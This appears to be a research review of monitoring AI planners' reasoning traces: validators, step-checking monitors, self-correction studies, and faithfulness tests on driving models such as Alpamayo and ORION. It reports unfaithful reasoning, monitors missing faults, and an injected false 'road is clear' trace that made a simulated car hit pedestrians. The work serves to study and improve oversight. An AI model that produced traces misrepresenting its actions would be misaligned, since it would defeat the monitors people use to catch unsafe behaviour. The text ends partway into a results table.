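The success rates, in per cent, cover all five domains:

| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
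| Stop at the first valid plan, no feedback | 13.0 | 60.0 | 88.6 |
| Check the finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| SafeInferCom and checks on finished plans | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Stopping at the first valid plan keeps the model from overwriting it. This let the 32B model solve 29 more problems, the same number it had previously failed after producing a valid plan. The 14B model gained more from feedback on errors than from stopping early, rising from 60.0% to 78.2%. The 7B model gained little from either, presumably because it couldn't repair a plan even when told exactly what was wrong.

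The 14B model did even better with the older method of checking the finished plan and trying again, though it generated about a quarter more text. For the 32B model, the two methods differed by three problems in 500. These results support using both methods rather than replacing checks on finished plans with checks during reasoning. The combination solved the most problems with all three models and needed less text than checks on finished plans alone.

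Results elsewhere were uneven. On Logistics problems, SafeInferCom alone raised the success rates of two small models from other families only from 64% to 67% and from 6% to 7%. In VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, the 14B model improved from 20% to 59% and the 32B model from 34% to 52%, but they generated around three times as much text. In the five benchmark domains, the 32B model took about two minutes per problem with or without SafeInferCom, so the method is better suited to a robot that plans before it moves than to a car in traffic.

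Every intervention relies on the plan that the model writes on the side branch. To test this step, Xu and colleagues annotated 128 checkpoints from ten problems by hand, and the extracted plans matched the annotations in 87.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working from the same text, matched them in 62.5%, and its errors often came from adding actions to complete the plan. An extraction error can't let a bad plan through, because the system returns the same plan that VAL tested. But it can make the system insert a correction for a mistake the model never made.

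### What the validator takes for granted

VAL's verdict is reliable only if the specification correctly lists every relevant object, starting fact, action and constraint. Xu and colleagues exclude errors in perception, physical execution and task translation from their guarantee. In their robot-arm demonstration, for which they reported no success rates, a vision-language model turned a camera image into the starting facts. If such a model records block 3 as being on the table when it is on block 2, the planner and the validator both use the wrong fact, and an impossible plan can pass.

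When a complete specification exists, a language model may be unnecessary. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible action sequences, solved all 500 benchmark problems. Xu and colleagues respond that language models can interpret loosely worded tasks, and that settings like VirtualHome have a validator but no ready-made classical planner. This is a reasonable answer for household robots, but it makes VirtualHome the more relevant test, and even the combined method succeeded in at most 69% of tasks there.

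Some researchers try to obtain the specification automatically. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) has a language model translate each plan into a formal model and a property in temporal logic. Temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events, and it can also guard single actions. A conventional program then checks whether the property holds. If the translation is wrong, the program's proof will be correct but will apply to a different plan. *interwhen* (2026) derives some of its verifiers from written policies. It also recovers intermediate states by branching the model's generation. In simulated telecom tasks, it raised one 30-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 32% to 87%. This result may not carry over to robots, because customer service policies are easier to write down than the contents of a kitchen.

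### A second model that reads each step

A monitor that reads the reasoning directly needs no formal specification. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a second language model alongside the first as such a monitor. Each time the first model completes a paragraph, the second receives the problem and all the text so far, but judges only the newest paragraph. Its prompt lists nine types of error. Three involve misreading the problem, such as overlooking a constraint. Three are errors in execution (logical fallacies, miscalculations and contradictions). The last three are loops, drift away from the goal, and premature conclusions. The prompt excludes guesses and questions, since "maybe X is true" is not yet a claim. If the second model finds an error, it outputs the type, a quotation and an explanation, and the system halts the first model.

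With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the second model, the monitor identified the first faulty step in 87.11% of 450 flawed traces and raised a false alarm on two of 193 correct ones (1.04%). The list of error types was essential for locating some faults, and raised the share of loops the model located from 2% to 94%. Even so, the model located only 42% of overlooked constraints, and no other model tested located more than 52%. An overlooked constraint leaves nothing false in the text, so the monitor has to detect an omission. Robots receive many instructions that a plan could overlook in this way, such as to stay off the wet floor while fetching a cup.

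The traces came from mathematics and question answering, and many from deliberate attacks on the model, so the figures don't predict performance on robot plans. The monitor's reliance on paragraphs also caused a failure. One model fell into a loop without starting a new paragraph, so the monitor received nothing until the model finished 42 seconds later, and then took another eight seconds to process the output.

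A language model that reads every paragraph also uses a lot of computation. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, replaced it with a fast "decision model" that outputs a single number, the probability *p* that a given statement about the trace is true. One such statement is that the reasoning has noticed missing information but is still trying to produce a definite answer. A robot planner would fit this description if its trace mentioned two drawers and it then picked one without asking. The system takes a reading about every 256 tokens (word fragments) and updates a score *S*:

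S(new) = max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

A reading of 0.8 adds 1.39 to the score, and a reading of 0.3 subtracts 0.85. When the score first rises above zero, the system inserts a reminder into the trace and resets the score. If the behaviour persists and the score reaches a threshold, the system ends the reasoning and steers the model towards a refusal. Qian and colleagues used a threshold of 4 for one model, which three readings of 0.8 in a row after the reminder would reach. On mathematical problems that lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves, the rate of correct refusals rose from 70.5% to 87.2%. For a different fault, endless re-checking of a finished answer, the method cut one model's reasoning by 36% without lowering its average accuracy. Like Wang and colleagues' monitor, it depends on symptoms in the text, so it would have no effect on a planner whose trace never mentions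 the second drawer.

### The dispute over self-correction

All these methods use another program or model. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can catch its own errors by reviewing its answer without outside feedback. For planning, *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises the sceptics' findings: self-critique can make plans worse, and the measured gains come from a sound external verifier. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, whose results Bohnet and colleagues reproduce, the success rate in Blocksworld rose from 40% to 55% when the model criticised its own plans and to 87% with a perfect verifier. In a version that disguised the names of the actions, self-critique reduced the success rate from 4% to zero.

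Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained much better results with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems without reviewing its plans. It solved 89.3% when it reviewed each plan five times, took a majority vote, and tried again after a rejection, up to ten times. With a perfect verifier in place of the votes, it solved 91.5%.

Their prompt explains much of the difference. It tells the model to go through the actions one by one, recalling each action's preconditions, checking them, and writing out the new state, as a validator does. On a harder set of problems, the best version of the method raised success from 57% to 84.6%. As Bohnet and colleagues removed the definitions of the actions, then the three-part procedure, and finally the instruction to verify each action, success fell to 57.5%, which erased almost all of the gain. The most common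 error throughout was approving a faulty plan. Self-critique of this kind therefore works best where the rules are explicit, but a conventional validator could do the same work there without approving faulty plans. Its practical value for robots would lie in tasks with rules that people can state in words but haven't formalised.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. One task was to find values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. On this task, a second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice questions that tested general reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and spoiled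 13.25%. Across kinds of reasoning problem, the gain was larger where answers were easier to check.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open-weight models and found that self-revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang cautions that the rules for extracting answers can change such results, and checked the underlying records for only two of the arithmetic tests. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes self-correction as mixed and often harmful, but external or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison it lists.

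Self-correction also becomes less useful as planners improve, and they have improved a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can produce valid Blocksworld plans for up to 477 blocks, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). The rates of overwriting and missed errors that Xu and colleagues reported may not apply to models this strong, although a robot that runs its planner on board may have to use a smaller model.

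Zhang gives a formula that explains why a strong model can lose by revising its answers. If *A* is the share of answers that are right at first, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·R − A·H

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially answered 1,220 of 1,319 arithmetic problems correctly. Revision repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled 31 of the right ones (2.5%). Accuracy fell slightly, even though the repair rate was more than ten times the damage rate, because there were far more right answers to spoil. A length limit had cut off about half of the reasoning traces, so the figures may differ for complete reasoning. A validator with a correct specification never rejects a valid plan, so the damage rate, *H*, is zero and retrying after a rejection can't lower the success rate.

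## Does the stated reasoning drive the action?

In Blocksworld, the text that the model writes is the plan, so a fault in the text is a fault in what the robot will do. This is not guaranteed in a vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo, whose second network generates the trajectory from internal representations of both the written trace and the camera images. If the car slows for a cyclist, the sentence "slow down for the cyclist" may have contributed, or the images alone may have been enough. A monitor that reads the trace can find errors in what the plan is based on only if the trace influenced the plan.

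Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the machine's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that chose the action. Reasoning could be functional without being faithful if writing a sentence improved the trajectory only by adding computation beforehand, whatever the words were.

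Some evidence suggests that Alpamayo's reasoning contributes to the trajectory it plans. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with its usual reasoning trace and once with the trace cut to a single token. The average distance from the recorded path was 2.01 metres with the full trace and 2.31 metres with the shortened one. The full trace also helped under all eight kinds of image degradation they tested. These results don't show whether the trajectory depends on the meaning of the trace.

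The tests for whether stated reasoning drives the action come from research on language models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Turpin and colleagues found that cues absent from the reasoning could shift answers by up to 36%.

### Overwriting the decision

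Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by an intervention. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "lane keeping", and then outputs 24 positions covering the next six seconds. To test it, someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" and lets the planner generate the trajectory with the images unchanged. If the reasoning is faithful, the path turns right. If the path stays in the lane, information from the images has reached the trajectory by a route that bypasses the text. With *d* as the inserted decision, the requirement is

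P(trajectory | images, decision overwritten with d) = P(trajectory | d)

Replacing a justification earlier in the trace must likewise change the decision and then the path.

The images appear only on the left of this equation. Taken literally, the equation would rule out any usable car, because "turn right" doesn't give the position of the kerb. In a workable version, the text would determine the manoeuvre and the images would determine its exact path. Foutter and colleagues use the test as a definition and don't score planners on it, because it is impractical to optimise for in training. They derive a weaker requirement from it, which a judge can apply to traces without changing them.

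### Five checks that a faithful trace must pass

| Pair that must agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description mentions a green light, but the light is red |
| Scene description and justification | The justification cites a pedestrian who is not in the description |
| Justification and decision | The justification argues for stopping, but the decision is to hold a set speed |
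| Decision and trajectory | The decision is "turn right", but the path goes straight |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification is about braking to a stop, but the speed rises |

A trace passes only if all five pairs agree. Comparing the justification directly with the trajectory catches contradictions that comparing each with the decision label could miss. The label "speed adapt" covers both speeding up and slowing down, so a trajectory could match it and still contradict a justification about slowing for a bend.

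Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful trace always passes if the judge makes no errors and each stage carries out the ordinary meaning of the one before it. Under those conditions, any mismatch shows that the trace is unfaithful somewhere between the image and the path.

All five pairs can agree even when the trace does not explain the plan. At a red light, a model could compute a stopping trajectory directly from the image and write "stop for the red light" from the same image. The pairs would agree, but overwriting the written decision with "proceed" would not make the car move. A runtime monitor built from these checks could therefore justify an alarm, but the absence of an alarm would not show that the trace explains the plan.

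Foutter and colleagues also examined what happens to traces when training improves the driving. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. An annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the real one. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory while the trace stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the trace improved too. When the two traces were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not they fitted the scene.

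Two hundred samples across six categories provide little evidence about any one category. The comparison also doesn't show that the trajectory is independent of the text, since reinforcement learning may have improved the network that generates the path. But it does mean that a better driving score is not evidence of a better trace, so a monitor that reads traces needs new tests after further training, as it does after distillation.

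### Training a planner to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues needed a fast automatic judge to train a planner whose traces pass more of the checks, so they built Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that outputs the probability that a pair agrees. They trained it on 40,000 records and introduced inconsistencies into half of them, either by swapping parts between records or by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite one part. Gemini also labelled the records. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check and excluding ties. Gemini's instructions differed from the definition in one way, because they had it compare the justification with the camera image instead of the scene description. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent pairs equally, was 0.87.

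The planner's reward was the negative of its path error, plus the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, plus a term for correct formatting. The logarithms make one bad pair outweigh several good ones. Five pairs at 0.9 contribute −0.5, but if one of them falls to 0.01 the total drops to −5.0. Foutter and colleagues trained on driving scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany:

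| Reward in reinforcement learning | Path error (m) | Justification fits trajectory | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Path error only | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Own reasoning supports the path better than swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by a general-purpose model | 4.28 | 64.8% | 57.5% |
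| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces, but its path error was about 4% higher than with training on path error alone. Nearly four in ten of its traces still failed at least one check. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final traces, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with Gemini's scoring tendencies. The reward based on swapped reasoning is the closest of these to the overwriting test, because it compares how probable the planner's path is after its own reasoning and after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. It produced almost the same consistency as training on path error alone, so if it did make the trajectory depend more on the text, that did not noticeably improve consistency.

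Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare emergencies. They had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes and judge each planner's reaction. The planner trained with Pinocchio reacted coherently in both trace and trajectory in five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of two scenes that Foutter and colleagues report as a 1.6-fold improvement. The separate scores for trace and trajectory matter more for monitoring. The Pinocchio planner's trajectory reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its trace identified the hazard and gave a suitable response in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car would therefore have reacted to something that its trace did not properly report. None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough indication.

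### Replacing the text in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber replaced the reasoning traces of trained models and measured how the trajectories changed. They tested Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION's trace consists of a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving instruction. As a control, they passed each model's own trace through the same replacement procedure, and the trajectory did not change in any of 24 experiments.

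*ORION* (2025) reported that the ORION system's trajectory follows its reasoning instruction, and a simple observational test seems to support this. Nguyen and colleagues compared the change of speed in the text with the change in the planned motion. For ORION, the two agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. Much of that disagreement was harmless, because the car slowed early and the text still included an instruction to slow down when the car was barely moving.

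ORION's text affects its path, but through patterns that have nothing to do with the text's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. When they shuffled the trace's words into nonsense, the distance fell at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. When they replaced the whole trace with repetitions of "depicts", a word found in all of ORION's traces on that road, it fell at 90.4% of steps, by 0.85 metres. Of the traces they wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made the car brake more than usual.

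The meaning of the reasoning text affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On the same empty road, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text about a car was inserted at every step, these small differences accumulated, and the model was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. On another road, the model using its own text kept stopping for speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish in all four attempts, but it finished every time when its text was replaced with text about accelerating.

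The effects in Alpamayo 1 were three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA used in version 1.5 to tie reasoning to action. Version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which change caused the difference.

A reasoning trace that influences the car can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 had always stopped for these obstacles when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The images overrode the text when the obstacle was large and obvious. NVIDIA trained the model on real footage,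 and the unfamiliar look of the simulator probably weakened its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper bounds. For a model of this kind, a monitor that caught a false "road is clear" before the second network generated the path could prevent a collision. The same monitor would not change how ORION drives, because ORION does not use the meaning of its text.

### Changing the meaning and changing the wording

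Any edit might disturb a model merely because the words are new to it. To allow for this, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the resulting shift from the shift caused by each edit. For scale, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. Their tests used recorded real driving and added a fourth model, AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then generates its path as a series of tokens.

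| Average shift in the path (m) | Trace deleted | Trace replaced by filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

A typical rewritten decision changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and moved the obstacle to match. For ORION, this had no more effect than a paraphrase, which agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found on different roads with a different method. Removing AutoVLA's text affected it more than changing the text's meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three of Manalu and colleagues' changes in meaning: rewritten decisions, negated decisions, and sentences from other scenes. Alpamayo 1 responded strongly to rewritten decisions but barely to the other two changes.

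Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed the planned path no more than rephrasing it did. The model seems able to produce roughly the same plan from the images and the car's recent motion alone, and the text makes a difference mainly when it conflicts with them. A wrong trace can therefore make the plan worse even in scenes where a correct one contributes little.

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. They differ more over what to compare the effect with than over its size. Nguyen and colleagues, working in a simulator, divide the shift in the path by its variation from step to step, and by that measure a third of a metre is a large effect. Manalu and colleagues, using real footage, compare the shift with the effect of blanking every camera, and the largest text effect is 19% of that. Few single facts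 about a scene would move a path as much as losing all sight of it, so 19% is not obviously small. A rewritten decision moved the far end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres, which is enough to matter when passing a parked lorry.

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the paths that followed them, using only scenes in which the trace committed to left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This measure is crude because it uses only the end of the path. A car that nudges right around a lorry on a road that bends left may finish well to the left, so the figures probably overstate the contradictions in Alpamayo, whose traces often concern small nudges. AutoVLA shows the reverse of Alpamayo's pattern: its text and path usually agree, but its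 path responds only to a limited extent when the text's meaning changes. A common cause would explain this, because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path will tend to go left even if neither depends on the other.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a trace had cited, such as a stopped lorry, from every camera frame and had the model write new reasoning. The new traces never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. But the new trajectories did not always match the new text. In one example from Alpamayo 1.5, the trace changed from nudging right to nudging left while the trajectory stayed nearly the same.

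*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model whose training included reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. Changing "grasp" to "release" in its reasoning trace altered the gripper's approach to the target by 0.1 millimetres, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gibberish changed the robot's actions more often than this reversal did. So even a monitor that perfectly corrected such a robot's reasoning could have almost no influence on the arm.

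### When the trace changes with the image

On the road, the reasoning trace changes because the scene or the image quality has changed, so a monitor might treat an unexpected change as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, measured how well this would work. They degraded Alpamayo 1's camera images with noise, fog, darkness or glare and compared the resulting output with that for the clean images. In one case, the clean images produced a trace about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, while the degraded images produced one about keeping the lane on the grounds that nothing needed attention.

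When the trace changed at all, the trajectory shifted by 21.8 metres on average, against 4.1 metres when the trace stayed word for word the same, a ratio of 5.3. By the formula in *Lost in Fog*, each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of the path, not how far off course the car would be. A gap of 2.7 metres at every point would give 21.8, and a gap of half a metre would give 4.1.

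Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated each changed trace as an alarm and each plan shift above 5 metres as an unsafe event. Precision was 0.83 and recall was 0.65. The alarm went off in 10% of the cases without an unsafe event, rising to 27% under the heaviest noise. About 44% of the degraded cases counted as unsafe, so precision would be far lower in ordinary driving, where large shifts are rarer. An "unsafe" shift also means only that the plan changed. The average distance from the recorded driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise, so many of the altered plans were about as good as the originals.

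The result is a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. A degraded image can change the sentence and the path separately. Sampling could also contribute to the correlation. If the path generator drew its random numbers from the same stream as the text, a change in the sentence's length would change those numbers and therefore the path. A monitor could still use a correlation, but in traffic it would have no clean copy of the image to compare against. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from successive moments instead, but they have not yet tested this. They also found that Alpamayo 1's traces worded claims such as "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently when the images were corrupted as when they were clean, so a monitor that searched for expressions of doubt would miss the corruption.

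### How much one sentence leaves open

A reasoning trace may influence the plan but still be too brief to determine it. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only Alpamayo's sentence for each of 1,181 clips and had it predict whether the planned path would stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right in 84.3% of clips, a modest gain over the 75.5% it would have scored by always predicting "no stop". The sentence did help distinguish the cases, since 63.6% of the plans stopped when the language model predicted a stop, compared with 5.8% when it predicted no stop.

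The 1,181 clips shared only 258 different sentences. In 36.9% of clips, the sentence also appeared with the opposite outcome in another clip. The most common sentence, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 plans that covered between 10 and 208 metres. Some of this variation is expected, because keeping distance means different things in a queue and on a motorway. But a monitor could not use this sentence to check whether the planned speed was safe for the gap ahead. Feng and colleagues also made small, deliberate changes to the images in 154 scenes. In 52.6% of those scenes, the changes produced a path with a new collision while the sentence stayed identical.

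### What kind of link a monitor needs

The findings differ partly because the models are built differently. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token, which may lose most of the meaning, while Alpamayo's path generator has access to the representation of every word. The results also depend on the intervention. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace would make the reasoning look irrelevant, but reversing the trace shows that it affects the action. An inserted sentence may also be one the model would never write in that scene. The test then shows how the text can affect the action, but not how often it does so in normal driving.

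Whether a monitor needs the reasoning trace to cause the action depends on what the monitor does after it finds a fault. A monitor that only raises an alarm can work without this causal link, as long as bad traces and bad paths tend to occur together. Agreement that comes from a common cause is unreliable, though. A camera fault that hides a pedestrian can produce both the text "the road is clear" and a path straight ahead, so comparing the two would miss the danger. If the monitor inserts a correction into the trace, as SafeInferCom does for symbolic plans, the action has to depend on the meaning of the text. Among the driving models here, Alpamayo 1.5 is the best candidate for such corrections, but it is also the one that drove into pedestrians when given false text.

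Nguyen and colleagues suggest either detecting false statements before they reach the path generator or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. Detection requires a judge that understands the scene better than the planner does, and models of this type may not understand it well enough. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models on questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes, and four of the thirteen scored below chance. Limiting the text's influence would protect the car from false statements, but a monitor would then learn less about the plan by reading the text.

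## Can stated reasoning be checked against planned motion?

The validator in SafeInferCom relied on a prewritten specification. Nobody can write one that covers every street, but a driving model that explains each plan may provide a substitute. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) proposes using the model's trace as a specification, which the model writes anew for each plan. If Alpamayo's trace gives a lane change to the left as the plan, for example, a monitor can test whether the trajectory enters the left lane. A match would not prove the trace's faithfulness, which Foutter and colleagues treat as a further requirement. But a mismatch can justify an alarm whether or not the text influenced the path.

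The check is useful only if the sentence is sound, because a path that carries out a bad sentence will pass, and if software can express the sentence and the path in the same terms. Yu and colleagues tested both conditions on DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with its trajectory. They ran the model in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, on scenes reconstructed from real drives. Because they chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scene and decision, the rates below describe this benchmark and not ordinary driving.

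### When the sentence itself is wrong

Yu and colleagues call a sentence reliable if it is grounded, safe and coherent. It is grounded if the camera images support every fact it cites. "Stop because the light is red" fails if the relevant light isn't visibly red, and a claim that the car ahead is slower fails if the images don't show the two cars' relative motion. The sentence is safe if following it would not make a collision unavoidable, put others at significant risk, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law. It is coherent if the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre. The annotators made these judgments without seeing the trajectory, so its quality could not influence their ratings.

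Of the 150 sentences, 50 failed: 43 cited something the scene did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent, with 6 sentences failing on two counts. One sentence was about keeping distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane", but the vehicle was in the next lane. Another proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

| Decision in the sentence | Reliable sentences |
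|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Speed up to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The rows overlap because one sentence can contain both a decision about speed and a decision about lateral position. Reliability is highest for routine driving and lowest for manoeuvres that depend on lane layout or a gap in traffic, so the specification is weakest in some of the situations where a monitor would be most useful.

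Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report worse figures for Alpamayo 1 in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, but their automatic check is harder to interpret. They generated 300 outputs from 100 recorded clips, used keywords to find the objects mentioned in each sentence, and compared these with the labelled objects in the scene. The score, which averaged 35.3%, is the number of objects that are both mentioned and present, divided by the number that are either mentioned or both present and relevant. If a scene contains a car ahead, a pedestrian and a crossing vehicle, a sentence that mentions only the car ahead scores one third, even though it contains nothing false.

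The same study found that 94 outputs failed to mention a pedestrian, but its rule counted anyone up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side. Alpamayo's traces are meant to give only the causes of a decision, so leaving out someone on the pavement behind the car is not an error. The rule was also too lenient in accepting any vehicle ahead within four metres to either side as a "lead vehicle". That can include a car in the next lane, which is the mistake Yu and colleagues' annotators caught. This method found an invented object in 8.9% of outputs, whereas the human annotators found unsupported claims in 29% of Alpamayo 1.5's sentences.

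Nguyen and colleagues also checked for invented objects in the CARLA simulator, which has an exact list of the objects in each scene. In scenes with pedestrians, the rate of invented objects was 3% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models and 60% to 72% for ORION. ORION was trained in CARLA and Alpamayo was not, so unfamiliarity with the simulator does not explain ORION's higher rate.

Even a crude soundness score contains some information about the plan. Mayumu and colleagues combined their object score with a check on the stated action. Outputs that scored at least 50% had an average path error of 1.69 metres, compared with 2.28 metres for the rest.

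### Putting the sentence and the path in the same terms

Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with reliable sentences. The annotators judged whether each path carried out its sentence, and 26 paths did not. A pair counts as inconsistent if the path contradicts the stated manoeuvre, leaves it out or departs from it materially. For example, a pair is inconsistent if the path stays in lane after a sentence about changing lanes, or only slows down after a sentence about stopping.

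This comparison is hard to automate for two reasons. The model can describe the same manoeuvre in many ways, such as "move over" or "merge right". Its description also refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory contains only the car's own motion. Yu and colleagues built three monitors that deal with these problems to different degrees.

The rule-based monitor reconstructs the consistency check that NVIDIA used in training *Alpamayo-R1*. It uses one list of manoeuvre labels for both the sentence and the planned path, assigning them to the sentence with a dictionary of 200 phrases and to the path with thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. The pair passes if every label from the sentence also appears in the path, in the same order.

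The ego-frame monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the sentence and the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration at points 0.8 seconds apart along the path. It outputs a score from 1 (the path contradicts the sentence) to 5 (they clearly agree), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The positions are relative to a straight line along the car's initial heading, so the judge has no information about where the lane goes.

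The lane-aware monitor adds that information. It takes the lanes from a detailed map, lists the routes the car could follow from its current position, and selects the one that fits the path best:

best route = the route with the smallest sum of (sideways distance from path point to lane centre)²

The judge then also receives the path's distance from the centre of that lane at each point. These distances may be small even when the path takes a wrong turn at a junction, because it may closely fit the wrong route. The judge would have to detect such a turn from the change in heading, which the prompt includes.

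One pair of sentence and path shows why the judge needs to know the car's position in the lane. Alpamayo's sentence was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Given only the raw path, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge flagged a contradiction. But the car started 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre and finished 0.54 metres left of it, so it moved 1.5 metres left within the lane. The path still ended to the right because the lane itself bends about 8.1 metres to the right over that stretch. Given the distances from the lane's centre, the same judge correctly accepted the pair.

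According to NVIDIA, the newer Alpamayo 2 Super model can output labels such as "yield", "change lanes" and "stop" alongside its trajectory. A monitor using these labels would not have to interpret free-form text, but it would still need the positions of lanes and other vehicles to test whether the path fits the label.

### Accuracy of the three monitors

Yu and colleagues tried four judges: Qwen3.5-4B (a small open model), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (a large open model), Claude Opus 5.5, and Jev 1.14, which outputs a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. They ran each combination three times, and the table gives the run with the median F1.

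| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
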